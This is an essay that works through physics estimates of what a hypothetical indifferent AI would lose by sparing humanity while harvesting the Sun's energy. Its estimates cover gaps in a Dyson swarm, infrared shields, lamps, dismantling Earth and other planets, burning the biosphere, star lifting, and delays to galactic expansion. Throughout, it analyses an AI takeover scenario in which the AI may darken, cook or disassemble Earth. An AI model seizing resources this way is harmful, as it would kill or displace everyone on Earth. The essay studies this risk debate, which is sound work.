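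(340 ÷ 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^(1/4) ≈ 278 K

or 5 °C on average, about 10 °C colder than now. This is only a rough estimate, since some wavelengths would still reach the ground. Much of the Earth would freeze, but the tropics probably would not.

Plants would die everywhere, and people who depended on them would starve long before the oxygen ran out. The air contains about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of oxygen, enough for 8.2 billion people to breathe for almost 500,000 years.

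Earth gets much colder if the AI stores the energy, or uses it to launch probes or power lasers pointed out of the solar system. If a share b of the Sun's output leaves in this way, the estimate becomes

T = 278 K × (1 − b)^(1/4)

Sending away a tenth lowers the average temperature to −2 °C, and sending away a third lowers it to −22 °C. The AI could also cool Earth without storing anything, by pointing its radiators north and south, away from the plane of the planets' orbits.

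If no energy reached Earth, Soares would be right within days. Caltech estimates that if the Sun stopped shining, Earth's surface would fall below the freezing point of seawater within about a week, and to around −70 °C in a year or so. The deepest ocean water would take 1,000 years to freeze.

Earth would probably darken gradually. Wright suggests that a swarm might grow without any grand plan, as a forest slowly closes its canopy. But if the swarm doubled at a steady rate, the dimming would be slow only at first. Collectors that block 1.5 percent of the Sun's light are six doublings away from blocking nearly all of it.

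### Collectors beyond Earth's orbit

A Dyson swarm beyond Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated that life on Earth could continue only if a sphere made of solar panels was larger than Earth's orbit. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* explains that a smaller sphere would get too hot for its panels to work well or would block too much of Earth's sunlight.

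Peters assumed that the panels use a semiconductor that absorbs and emits only part of the radiation, with a black layer on the outside to shed heat. According to pv magazine, such panels would reach about 400 K (127 °C) at Earth's distance from the Sun and could turn at most 25 percent of the light into electricity. A larger sphere is cooler and more efficient but takes more material.

Even outside Earth's orbit, a complete sphere would warm Earth by about 140 °C, according to Peters, because its inner face would radiate onto the planet from every side. The sphere can lose energy only from its outer face, so it heats up until that face radiates as much energy as the Sun supplies. Just outside Earth's orbit, that is 1,361 watts per square metre. The inner face is at the same temperature, so it radiates the same amount inwards, onto all of the Earth, day and night. Added to the 238 watts of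 absorbed sunlight, this comes to about 1,600 watts per square metre. To shed that much heat, Earth would have to radiate at about 410 K instead of its current 255 K. That is a warming of about 155 °C, reasonably close to Peters's result.

Giving a closed sphere a mirrored inner surface wouldn't help. A surface that emits little infrared also absorbs little, so the radiation would bounce around inside until it was as intense as between black walls. (The optical circulators that Wright describes, devices that can let light in one way without letting it return the same way, might get around this.)

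Peters's compromise is a partial sphere 2.13 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, well beyond Mars. It covers 22 percent of the sky, uses 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon and produces 15.6 × 10²⁴ watts of electricity, 4 percent of the Sun's output. Earth warms by less than 3 °C. Most of the infrared can escape through the openings, so the warming depends on which way the panels radiate. If they shed heat equally from both faces, Earth would warm by roughly 7 or 8 °C. To keep the warming below 3 °C, they must send less than about a fifth of their heat inwards, so the inner face has to radiate much less than the outer one.

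Even so, Peters thinks Earth would need some form of temperature control, and he compares the warming to the path the climate is already on. A shade between Earth and the Sun could provide it. Reducing sunlight by 1.5 percent lowers the temperature at which Earth radiates by 1 °C, according to Centauri Dreams' *Sunshade* (2023), so offsetting 3 °C would mean blocking about 4.5 percent.

Four percent of the Sun's output is a poor compromise for an AI that can always use more energy. It could instead build a complete sphere much farther out. The infrared reaching Earth from the sphere's inner face weakens with the square of the sphere's radius, and about 10 watts per square metre would warm Earth by 3 °C. To keep warming to that level, the sphere would have to be 11.6 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, beyond Saturn, with 135 times the area of a sphere at Earth's distance. Some researchers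 have argued that an advanced civilisation would want such a cold sphere because cold machines can get more work out of each unit of energy. However, Wright finds that small, hot spheres generally make the best use of limited material. If he is right, an AI's first large swarm will probably be inside Earth's orbit and will need a gap to let sunlight reach Earth.

### How large the gap has to be

Yudkowsky estimates that an AI would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income by leaving a gap in the swarm for Earth's sunlight. That is the correct share for the light that reaches Earth, but the gap would have to let through much more, because the Sun is not a point source and much of the light passing through would miss Earth.

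For Earth to get full daylight, every place on its day side has to see the whole Sun. An opening in the swarm at Mercury's distance, just wide enough for a beam from the Sun's centre to cover the Earth, would be about 2,500 kilometres in radius. Through it, a person on Earth would see only a tiny patch of the Sun's face, and Earth would get about one part in 30,000 of its usual sunlight, roughly as much as in late twilight.

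The light that has to get through fills a tapering tube, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as the Earth at the other. If x is the collectors' distance from the Sun as a fraction of Earth's, the radius of the tube there is

r = (Sun's radius) × (1 − x) + (Earth's radius) × x

For Mercury's distance, x is 0.387, so

r = 6.957 × 10⁸ m × 0.613 + 6.378 × 10⁶ m × 0.387 ≈ 4.29 × 10⁸ m

The opening is 858,000 kilometres wide, more than twice the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Its share of a sphere at Mercury's distance, d, is

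πr² ÷ 4πd² = (4.29 × 10⁸ m)² ÷ [4 × (5.79 × 10¹⁰ m)²] ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

or 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure.

This opening has to follow Earth around the Sun, unless the AI leaves a permanent ring open in the swarm so that no collector passes between Earth and the Sun. The ring would take up r ÷ d, or 0.74 percent, of the sphere. One forum estimate of only 0.004 percent would be correct if the Sun were a point, but the Sun's actual size makes the ring about 170 times as wide.

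| Distance of the collectors from the Sun | Opening that follows Earth | Permanent ring |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of Earth's distance | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2% |
| Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74% |
| Venus's distance | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.18% |

The small, hot swarms that Wright favours therefore need the largest gaps. In Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault, the $77 request would rise to $2.3 million with the moving opening at Mercury's distance, or $1.3 billion with the ring.

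But nearly all of this light misses the Earth, and the AI could catch it with a second set of collectors farther out. The light that comes through the ring spreads to about 2.2 million kilometres above and below the plane of Earth's orbit. A belt of collectors just beyond that orbit could capture it with about a tenth of the main swarm's area, though the belt would have to send its own heat outwards. Each watt would take about 13 times as much collector area as in the main swarm. With the belt in place, the permanent loss of light falls back to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, and the AI would otherwise give up only material and effort.

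An AI in a hurry might not think the belt was worth building until it had finished the inner swarm. Until then, it would give up 0.74 percent of the Sun's output for the ring, far more than the billionth of its resources that Greenblatt uses as the upper end of a "small" motivation. The ring would take a large share of the AI's resources only while the Sun made up most of them.

### Keeping the gap in line with Earth

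Any gap left for Earth's sunlight would be in a swarm of separate objects, each in its own orbit. Freeman Dyson, the physicist who proposed these structures in 1960, had such a swarm in mind, though Yudkowsky writes of "a hole in a Dyson Shell". Wright (2020) explains in *Dyson Spheres* that a rigid shell would be unstable. The Sun's gravity exerts no net pull on a rigid shell around it, so nothing would keep the shell centred, and a small push could eventually send it drifting into the Sun.

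Yudkowsky and Soares write in a footnote on the If Anyone Builds It website that a gap following Earth is physically possible but wouldn't be easy to set up, because collectors closer to the Sun have to orbit faster. Earth takes a year to go around the Sun, but a collector at Mercury's distance takes 88 days. The collector moves at 48 kilometres a second, while the gap at that distance moves at only 11.5. Collectors behind the gap would soon move into it, and those ahead would move away from it.

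The AI could let the collectors drift and turn each one edge-on to the Sun as it crossed the gap. A collector in the same plane as Earth's orbit would enter the gap every 116 days and take up to 6.6 hours to pass through it. Collectors in tilted orbits would cross much less often. On average, a collector would lose 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of its working time, which equals the gap's share of the swarm's area. The collectors would need reliable timing and a way to turn, but very little fuel and no new physics.

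Another way is to make the collectors so light that sunlight holds them up. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, gives the weight per unit area at which the push of sunlight on a perfect mirror exactly balances the Sun's gravity:

σ = L ÷ (2πGMc)

A mirror weighing about 1.5 grams per square metre could hover without orbiting, held up by sunlight. That figure is the same at almost any distance from the Sun, because sunlight and gravity weaken at the same rate. A mirror at Mercury's distance that kept pace with Earth would need sunlight to support 94 percent of its weight, so it could weigh about 1.6 grams per square metre. An aluminium sheet that light would be 0.0006 millimetres thick.

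McInnes finds that a motionless swarm of such reflectors is normally unstable, but a dense enough cloud could in principle stabilise itself. His model is simplified, and he doesn't examine a cloud with a gap in it. Turning the collectors edge-on looks like the easier solution.

Either way, someone has to maintain the gap for as long as people depend on it. *Ground to Dust* (2025) notes that collisions become harder to avoid as collectors increase in number and size. A broken collector also can't turn out of the way. If wreckage covered 1.5 percent of the gap, Earth would lose 1.5 percent of its sunlight, enough to cool it by about 1 °C. The AI would have to clear the wreckage even if it no longer needed the swarm.

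### The infrared that comes with the sunlight

According to the same footnote on the book's website, infrared from the collectors "would cook Earth if it weren't carefully aimed". A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had already objected that, with a gap in the swarm, Earth would get its usual sunlight plus a similar amount of infrared.

If a Dyson swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated evenly and had a gap that let sunlight reach Earth, the planet would absorb its usual 238 watts per square metre from the Sun and up to 340 from the swarm. It would warm by roughly 60 to 70 °C, which would be deadly. Without the gap, Earth would be dark and cold. To keep the planet as it is, the AI would have to let sunlight through and also stop the swarm's heat from reaching Earth.

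The commenter suggested directing the infrared away from Earth or putting a shield above the planet. Directing it away is awkward for flat panels, because those between Earth and the Sun have to face the Sun, so their backs face Earth. They would need separate radiators with their edges towards the planet.

A simpler option is for the AI to place a mirror with a hole in the middle between Earth and the swarm. Seen from Earth, the infrared comes from a disc 46 degrees wide, while the Sun is only about half a degree wide, according to SPS Observer (2025), so the hole would let sunlight through and the rest of the mirror would reflect the infrared. The AI could put this shield near L1, a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth where a spacecraft can keep pace with the planet. There the hole would have a radius of about 13,000 kilometres and the whole shield a radius of about 640,000 kilometres,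 nearly as large as the Sun. In practice, the shield would be a formation of many small mirrors.

At 10 grams per square metre, the shield would have a mass of 1.3 × 10¹⁶ kilograms, about 1/70,000 the mass of Ceres and slightly more than that of the Stanford toruses needed to house everyone alive. Centauri Dreams notes that L1 is not stable, so the shield would need thrusters to stay in position, and sunlight would also push on it. The shield wouldn't take any energy from the AI, but it would be another large structure to build and maintain.

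### Mirrors and lamps

*What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, a forum question about an AI that is "moderately 'nice'" and leaves Earth alone, remarks that such an AI could probably redirect sunlight to Earth using few resources. It might use mirrors, or replace the sunlight with lamps.

With mirrors, the AI could put a permanent opening over one of the Sun's poles instead of in the plane of Earth's orbit. If no collector passed directly over the pole, a small hole would stay open there without any collector having to turn. Mirrors hovering in formation high above the hole could reflect sunlight to Earth. Mirrors can't make the Sun's surface look brighter than it is, so the formation would have to look as wide as the Sun from Earth. If it hovered as far above the Sun as Earth is from it, the formation would need a radius of about a million kilometres, and the opening below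 would take up about 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere. That is more than the moving gap but 150 times less than the ring.

Lamps could light Earth without an opening in the swarm. They can also leave out the wavelengths that plants don't use, which carry more than half of sunlight's energy. Plants and solar panels together use only about 0.5 percent of the sunlight absorbed at Earth's surface, according to Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*. Nearly all the rest warms the planet, and the swarm's infrared could provide much of that heat without using extra energy.

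About 45 percent of the energy in sunlight is usable by plants, which makes 7.8 × 10¹⁶ watts for the whole Earth. If the AI's panels turn a quarter of the sunlight they catch into electricity, and its lamps turn a third of the electricity into usable light, it has to set aside

7.8 × 10¹⁶ W × 4 × 3 ≈ 9.4 × 10¹⁷ W

or 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. This is five times the sunlight that Earth gets now, but almost 6,000 times less than passes through the moving gap at Mercury's distance.

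| How Earth gets its light | Share of the Sun's output given up, before any recovery |
|---|---|
| Permanent ring at Mercury's distance | 7.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Opening over the Sun's pole, with mirrors | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Opening at Mercury's distance that follows Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Lamps for the whole Earth | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Lamps for cropland only | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The lamps could orbit the Earth, or the AI could shine lasers from the swarm, since a laser beam spreads much less than sunlight and can come from a small source. Earth would still need partial protection from the swarm's infrared, because full lighting would add about 107 watts per square metre of absorbed heat to the 340 from the swarm. The total would be nearly twice what Earth absorbs today.

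The last row covers lighting only the 3 percent or so of Earth's surface where people grow crops. This would take less than a sixth of the energy in the sunlight Earth now receives and would still produce much of today's food. It would keep people alive on Earth, but forests, grasslands and ocean plankton would die in the dark.

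## Whether Earth would be taken apart for its matter and energy

An AI that kept Earth lit and cool might still want the planet as raw material. According to Wright, Freeman Dyson argued in 1966 that a civilisation could in principle take planets apart to get enough material for a metres-thick sphere around its star. If an AI took Earth apart, it would have to move people somewhere else or let them die.

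### Earth's share of the matter

Earth's share of the solar system's useful matter could be negligible or as much as half, depending on what counts as useful. IMCCE's *Numbers about the solar system III*, a table from a French astronomical institute, gives Earth's mass as 3.003 millionths of the Sun's. Earth makes up 0.22 percent of the combined mass of the eight planets, calculated from the same table.

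Most of the planets' mass is hydrogen and helium, which might fuel fusion reactors but can't form solar panels or computers. Anders Sandberg's *Dyson Sphere FAQ* estimates that the outer planets contain about 170 × 10²⁴ kilograms of heavier elements, compared with about 12 × 10²⁴ for everything from Mercury to the asteroid belt. The estimate for the outer planets is rough, and much of that material lies under thousands of kilometres of gas.

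| What counts as useful | Earth's share |
|---|---|
| All the matter in the Sun | 3 millionths |
| All the matter in the eight planets | 0.22% |
| Elements heavier than helium in all the planets | about 3% |
| Rock and metal from Mercury to the asteroid belt | about 50% |

Venus has another 41 percent of the inner solar system's rock and metal, and Mercury, Mars, the Moon and the asteroids have the remaining 9 percent. Human bodies would supply almost no matter, since all living people together weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, less than a tenth of a trillionth of Earth's mass.

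### Thirty-one years to take Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out a schedule for dismantling Mercury. They wanted to show how easily a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies, and the launches needed a Dyson swarm to power them. In their plan, machines mine Mercury, make the ore into mirrors and other collectors, and put these in orbit around the Sun. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the machines can mine faster and build more collectors. They assume that:

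- The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors gets back to Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material into space, which takes about nine million joules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing the material or is lost.
- Half of the material is suitable for collectors.
- Processing the material and placing the finished collectors in orbit takes five years.

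Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, would come to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

These assumptions are enough for a rough check. One square kilometre at that distance receives about 9.1 × 10⁹ watts, so about 3 × 10⁸ watts go into lifting. Over five years, or 1.58 × 10⁸ seconds, that lifts

3 × 10⁸ W × 1.58 × 10⁸ s ÷ (9 × 10⁶ J/kg) ≈ 5.3 × 10⁹ kg

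Half of this makes about 680 square kilometres of collectors. If every five-year round multiplies the area by 680, six rounds produce about 10¹⁷ square kilometres in 30 years, more than the 4.2 × 10¹⁶ needed to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's own calculation gives 31 years and 85 days.

Mercury would stay almost intact for the first 27 years and lose most of its mass in the last four. The power supply triples every year, so it delivers about 99 percent of its total energy in those last four years.

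Although the plan includes a five-year delay, the collectors' total area doubles roughly every six to eight months, faster than the roughly yearly doubling Binder estimates for automated industry on Earth. The swarm would take about 55 years to build if it doubled every year, and about a year if it doubled every week. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details matter little so long as the feedback loop works, and these figures support their argument. But nobody has built the machines the loop depends on, which would have to make everything they need from Mercury's ore.

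Heat would limit how fast Mercury could be taken apart. Most of the power beamed to the planet would turn into heat there, and Mercury could lose it only by radiating it from its surface. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman calculates that the Sun's full output would heat the surface to 97,000 K. The most heat-resistant material in the post melts at about 4,000 K. If half of the power lifted material and half became heat, dispersing Mercury would take about 50 years with the surface at 4,000 K and about 850 years at 2,000 K. If only a tenth of the power went into lifting, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, and the rest became heat on the planet, it would take nine times as long.

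The machines could avoid much of this by refining the ore in orbit. They could also make thinner collectors, and so lift much less of Mercury.

### Thick panels and thin mirrors

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how thick mirrors made from half of Mercury could be, but mirrors can be much thinner than that. They expect the actual mirrors to be films about 0.001 millimetres thick, supported by struts. Without the struts, an iron film that thick around the whole Sun at Mercury's distance would have a mass of 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, a thousandth of Mercury's mass or about a third of Ceres's.

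Armstrong says in *The far future of intelligent life* that assuming planets will be taken apart is conservative, because it is more daring to assume that better materials will make this unnecessary. One of the two co-authors later wrote in a forum discussion that he had come to prefer lightweight foil collectors, which could be built from only the largest asteroids, without using Mercury.

Solar panels can need far more material. The silicon in Peters's partial sphere beyond Mars would be about 0.2 millimetres thick, similar to an ordinary solar cell. The panels would be lighter per square metre than half-millimetre iron mirrors, but they would cover nearly seven times the area of a complete sphere at Mercury's distance.

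| Collectors | Mass per square metre | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| Iron mirrors from half of Mercury, around the whole Sun | 3.92 kg | 1.65 × 10²³ kg |
| Peters's silicon panels, over 22% of a larger sphere | 0.46 kg | 1.3 × 10²³ kg |
| Iron film 0.001 mm thick at Mercury's distance | 7.9 g | 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg |
| Film that sunlight holds up, at Earth's distance | 0.78 g | 2.2 × 10²⁰ kg |

The last row comes from the *Dyson Sphere FAQ*, which compares the total to the mass of the asteroid Pallas. (The 0.78 grams is right for a film that absorbs light. A perfect mirror could weigh twice as much.)

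Peters told pv magazine that the solar system has enough material for his design. The design needs about a seventh as much silicon as Earth contains. Mercury alone probably couldn't supply that much, because it is mostly metal and its rock contains perhaps a fifth of the amount. An AI that wanted thick silicon panels would therefore have a reason to mine the larger rocky planets, whereas one that used thin mirrors could collect the Sun's whole output without mining any planet.

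### The energy needed to disperse each planet

To take a planet apart completely, an AI has to lift every part of it out of the gravity of the rest. For a planet of mass M, radius R and escape speed v, with the same density throughout, this takes

3GM² ÷ 5R = 0.3 × M × v²

where G is the gravitational constant. Applied to the University of Rochester's table of masses and escape speeds, the formula gives 2.2 × 10³² joules for Earth. The real figure is about 2.5 × 10³², because Earth is densest at the centre. The Sun gives off that much energy in just over a week.

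| Body | Energy to disperse it (joules) | Same energy as the Sun's whole output for | Average per kilogram (million joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres | 7 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 seconds | 0.08 |
| Moon | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 5 minutes | 1.7 |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 80 minutes | 5.5 |
| Mars | 4.8 × 10³⁰ | 3.5 hours | 7.5 |
| Venus | 1.6 × 10³² | 5 days | 32 |
| Earth | 2.5 × 10³² | 7.5 days | 42 |
| Uranus | 1.2 × 10³⁴ | 1 year | 140 |
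| Neptune | 1.7 × 10³⁴ | 1.4 years | 170 |
| Saturn | 2.1 × 10³⁵ | 18 years | 380 |
| Jupiter | 2 × 10³⁶ | 170 years | 1,100 |

Dyson's 1960 estimate for Jupiter, which Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* discusses, was 10³⁷ joules, but this included rearranging the material afterwards.

An AI that wanted to spend the least energy per kilogram of material would mine the asteroids and the Moon first, then Mercury and Mars, then Venus, and Earth last among the rocky planets. Mercury also gets about 6.7 times as much sunlight per square metre as Earth, which is a good reason to start there. Harry (2026), *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, lists other bodies with weak gravity, including the moons of Jupiter and Saturn and the icy objects beyond Neptune. Together with Mercury, Mars, the Moon and the asteroids, these have only a little over a quarter of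 Earth's mass. Harry puts the mass of the Oort cloud, a vast region of comets, at more than three Earths, but it starts 2,000 times as far from the Sun as Earth is.

Being the last rocky planet to be taken apart might not protect Earth for long. With a complete swarm and the efficiencies that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the AI would have enough energy to disperse Earth in about seven and a half months. Heat would make the job take much longer. If Earth's surface had to stay at or below 2,000 K, and mining produced heat equal to the energy used to lift the material, the job would take about 17,000 years. With a hundredth as much heat, it would still take 170 years. For bodies of the same density, the minimum time set by heat grows with the cube of the radius, which is another reason to start with asteroids.

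People couldn't live on Earth while the AI took it apart. If the AI limited the heat from mining to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, which would warm the planet by about 0.7 °C, and half the energy it used became heat, it could lift only about 6 × 10¹⁴ kilograms a year, or one ten-billionth of Earth's mass.

### What Earth's matter would be worth

An AI with a working swarm could waste less energy by using more matter to make the swarm larger and colder, but the returns diminish steeply. Wright finds that halving the energy a swarm wastes takes 16 times as much mass.

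By the formula Wright uses, a swarm at Mercury's distance would waste at least about 11 percent of the Sun's energy. If the AI had built the swarm from Mercury and then added all of Earth, it would have about 19 times the mass and waste about 5 percent. The AI could then use roughly another 6 percent of the Sun's output. Within about four months, that extra energy would add up to the amount needed to disperse Earth, or within a few years if the lifting were inefficient. An indifferent AI that planned further ahead than that would have a reason to take Earth apart.

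Earth's matter could be worth more to an AI that mainly wants computation, because colder computers can use less energy for each operation. Wright calculates that doubling a swarm's mass raises its computing rate by about 20 percent. If an AI had already used every other rocky body in the inner solar system, adding Earth would roughly double the swarm's mass, so leaving the planet alone would mean giving up about a sixth of its potential computation. If the AI had also extracted the heavier elements from the outer planets, it would give up a little under 1 percent.

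Both shares are far larger than the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, which is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. For an AI confined to the solar system, Earth's matter might therefore be a much stronger reason to destroy the planet than its sunlight. These shares assume the AI has used up everything else and that more mass always means a proportionally larger swarm. They also shrink to almost nothing if the AI counts the matter around other stars.

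The AI could use virtually the whole planet without killing anyone if it moved everyone into Stanford toruses. Leaving people on Earth would set aside about 700 million times as much matter as building the toruses would take.

### Burning the biosphere

Soares expects an indifferent AI to burn the biosphere for energy. He recalled, without rechecking the calculation, that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

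This is roughly right for land. In 2018, Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon. Nearly all of it is on land, so it averages about 3 kilograms per square metre. Plant matter releases about 40 million joules for each kilogram of carbon it contains, and the ground receives about 16 million joules of sunlight per square metre per day:

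3 kg × 40 MJ/kg ÷ 16 MJ a day ≈ 7.5 days

A dense forest holds several times the average amount of living matter per square metre. The open ocean holds so little that burning all of it would yield about as much energy as an hour of sunlight delivers to the same area.

The land is worth more to the AI than the plants on it, because solar panels soon produce more energy than burning the plants they replace. A power station that turned 40 percent of the heat into electricity would get about 48 million joules, once, from an average square metre of plants. A square metre of solar panel with 20 percent efficiency would produce that much in 15 days and then keep producing.

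Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all life on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning that biomass would release about 2.2 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in 0.00006 seconds. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) gives the biosphere's mass as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ kilograms. Even if the upper figure were all dry fuel, burning it would release only as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 0.0005 seconds.

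An AI might still find the biosphere valuable early on, since it holds about as much energy as humanity now uses in 35 years. After industry had doubled six times, that energy would last only seven months. Soares is right that an AI could burn the biosphere and also use the Sun, but it would gain very little from burning the biosphere after those first few doublings.

### Fuel in the oceans

The oceans hold far more energy than the biosphere. About one in 6,400 of their hydrogen atoms is deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen that is easier to fuse. Fusing all of it, about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ kilograms, would release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, as much as the Sun gives off in half a day. The uranium and thorium in the continents could provide roughly the same amount, but the AI would have to process the Earth's crust to get them.

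The deuterium would supply only about 6 percent of the energy needed to disperse Earth, but if the AI kept the planet habitable, it would last over 400 million years at the same limit of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts. The AI could return the water after taking the deuterium out. An early AI could therefore fuel all the industry that people can tolerate on Earth without draining the oceans.

If the AI learned to fuse ordinary hydrogen in reactors, the oceans could supply about as much energy as the Sun emits in eight years. That would give the AI a stronger reason to take the water, but there is far more fuel elsewhere. Harry estimates that the hydrogen and helium in the four giant planets could release 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules, about as much as the Sun emits in four million years.

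### Mining the Sun

The Sun contains more rock-forming elements and metals than all the planets put together. They make up about 1.4 percent of its mass, which is over 4,000 times the mass of Earth. In *Lazarus Stars*, Scoggins and Kipping (2022) trace the idea of removing matter from a star, known as star lifting, to David Criswell in 1985. In the version Harry describes, a swarm directs power onto a small part of the Sun's surface until the gas there moves fast enough to escape.

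Removing mass from the Sun slowly would help life on Earth. The Sun is gradually getting brighter, and a lighter star burns its fuel more slowly. Scoggins and Kipping calculate that removing matter equal to about a fiftieth of the mass of Ceres from the Sun each year could keep Earth's sunlight constant and add 6 to 10 billion years to the main part of the Sun's life.

Lifting matter from the Sun is a very inefficient way to get building material. Each kilogram takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules to lift from the surface. (Harry's table gives a figure about ten times too low.) Even with the Sun's entire output, collecting one Earth's mass of heavier elements would take almost 7,000 years. Dispersing Earth would take a week of that output, so an AI that wanted rock and metal would mine the planets first.

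An AI might want the hydrogen instead, as fuel or as matter for a kind of computer that nobody has yet designed. According to one forum essay, an AI far more intelligent than people would turn at least half of the Sun into machines within 10,000 years. A commenter replied that dispersing the Sun would take as much energy as it emits in about 20 million years. Moving half of it in 10,000 years would therefore take roughly a thousand times the Sun's power output. Hydrogen fusion could in principle supply this, since fusing one kilogram releases enough energy to lift more than 3,000 kilograms out of the Sun. But if even a hundredth of that power became waste heat, it would be ten times the Sun's present output, enough to burn Earth long before the Sun went dark.

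An AI that removed the Sun's mass more slowly would still end sunlight. According to the *Dyson Sphere FAQ*, a star's brightness is proportional to its mass raised to a power between 3.5 and 4. A Sun with half its present mass would therefore settle at between a sixteenth and an eleventh of its present brightness. Below about 8 percent of its present mass, it would stop fusing hydrogen, and anyone still on Earth would need lamps even without a swarm blocking the light.

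## What a delay costs an AI that means to spread to other galaxies

An AI that wants to reach other galaxies has little reason to mind how much sunlight people use, provided its probes leave on time. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate in *Eternity in six hours* that a finished Dyson swarm could power the launch of probes to every reachable galaxy in about six hours. People could keep their sunlight for the rest of the Sun's life without delaying a launch. But a pause before the swarm is finished would delay every later step, including the launches.

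Both sides of the debate therefore measure the AI's loss mainly in time. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would burn the biosphere because the extra energy would speed up its thinking or its probes, letting it reach galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of reach. Christiano and Greenblatt also treat delay as nearly all the AI would lose by keeping humans alive.

### How fast galaxies slip out of reach

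The space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a probe sent towards a galaxy that is far enough away will never arrive, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit for a probe leaving now at 16.5 billion light years, measured by the galaxies' current distances. A probe that leaves a year later has one year less to travel, so the limit moves in by one light year.

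The reachable universe is a sphere with a radius of r light years, and a year's delay strips off a shell one light year thick. The share lost is

4πr² ÷ (4πr³ ÷ 3) = 3 ÷ r = 3 ÷ (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to 5 billion. He calculates that there are about 17.5 billion galaxies within reach, so the number lost is

17.5 × 10⁹ × 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 3 galaxies a year

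If each has a hundred billion stars, that is nearly 10,000 stars a second. (Three a year is an average. Gravity holds galaxies together in groups, and a whole group goes at once.)

A delay of a million years loses about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of 100 million years loses about 2 percent. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) concluded that humanity has no need to rush, because the share of galaxies lost is what matters.

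An AI with slower probes would lose the same share of its reachable galaxies to a delay, but fewer galaxies in total. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe can get only a tenth as far, so it can reach only a thousandth as many galaxies. An AI limited to that speed would lose about one galaxy for every 300 years of delay.

Waiting also wastes starlight. The Sun has roughly five billion years of fuel left, so the share of its remaining fuel that it burns each year is about the same as the share of reachable galaxies lost each year. But Ord notes that stars release less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent. An AI that could use black holes this way would lose little by missing the starlight.

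These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density, as in ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology. But according to *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025), distances measured by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), combined with other data, suggest that dark energy changes over time. The statistical significance is above three sigma, which chance alone would produce less than three times in a thousand.

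*Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) fits a simple model in which dark energy has recently weakened. In that model, the universe has a 93.8 percent probability of eventually ceasing to expand and collapsing. The evidence that dark energy is changing is not yet solid. In fits to DESI's first year of data, it is much weaker when nearby supernovae are left out, though the three-year data favour a change even without any supernovae.

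If dark energy behaves differently in the future, the total distance probes can travel would change, but they would still lose one light year by leaving a year late. If they could reach twice as far, the share of galaxies lost each year would halve, to one part in 11 billion, while the number lost would quadruple, to about 12. If the acceleration stopped for good, there might be no limit to their reach, and the share lost would fall to zero. In a universe that ends in collapse, the AI would lose only a month out of perhaps tens of billions of years.

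### How long the delay might be

Nobody has modelled the delay in detail. The published figures are guesses, and they answer slightly different questions:

| What the AI does | Estimated delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps Earth livable, if AI takes off extremely fast | Hours or days (Christiano) | 5 × 10⁻¹³ for a day | 0.008 |
| Keeps Earth livable | Nearer a month than a year (Christiano) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for a month | 0.25 |
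| Moves people into shelters | Probably under a month, very likely under a year (Greenblatt) | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a year | 3 |
| Spares Earth and does more of its growing in space | Under three years, probably under one (Greenblatt) | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for three years | 9 |

The first row is Christiano's reading of the views associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. He finds those views implausible. If he has read them correctly, the people most convinced that an AI would kill everyone also think sparing everyone would take the least time. The two beliefs are consistent because they expect the AI to be unwilling to wait even an hour.

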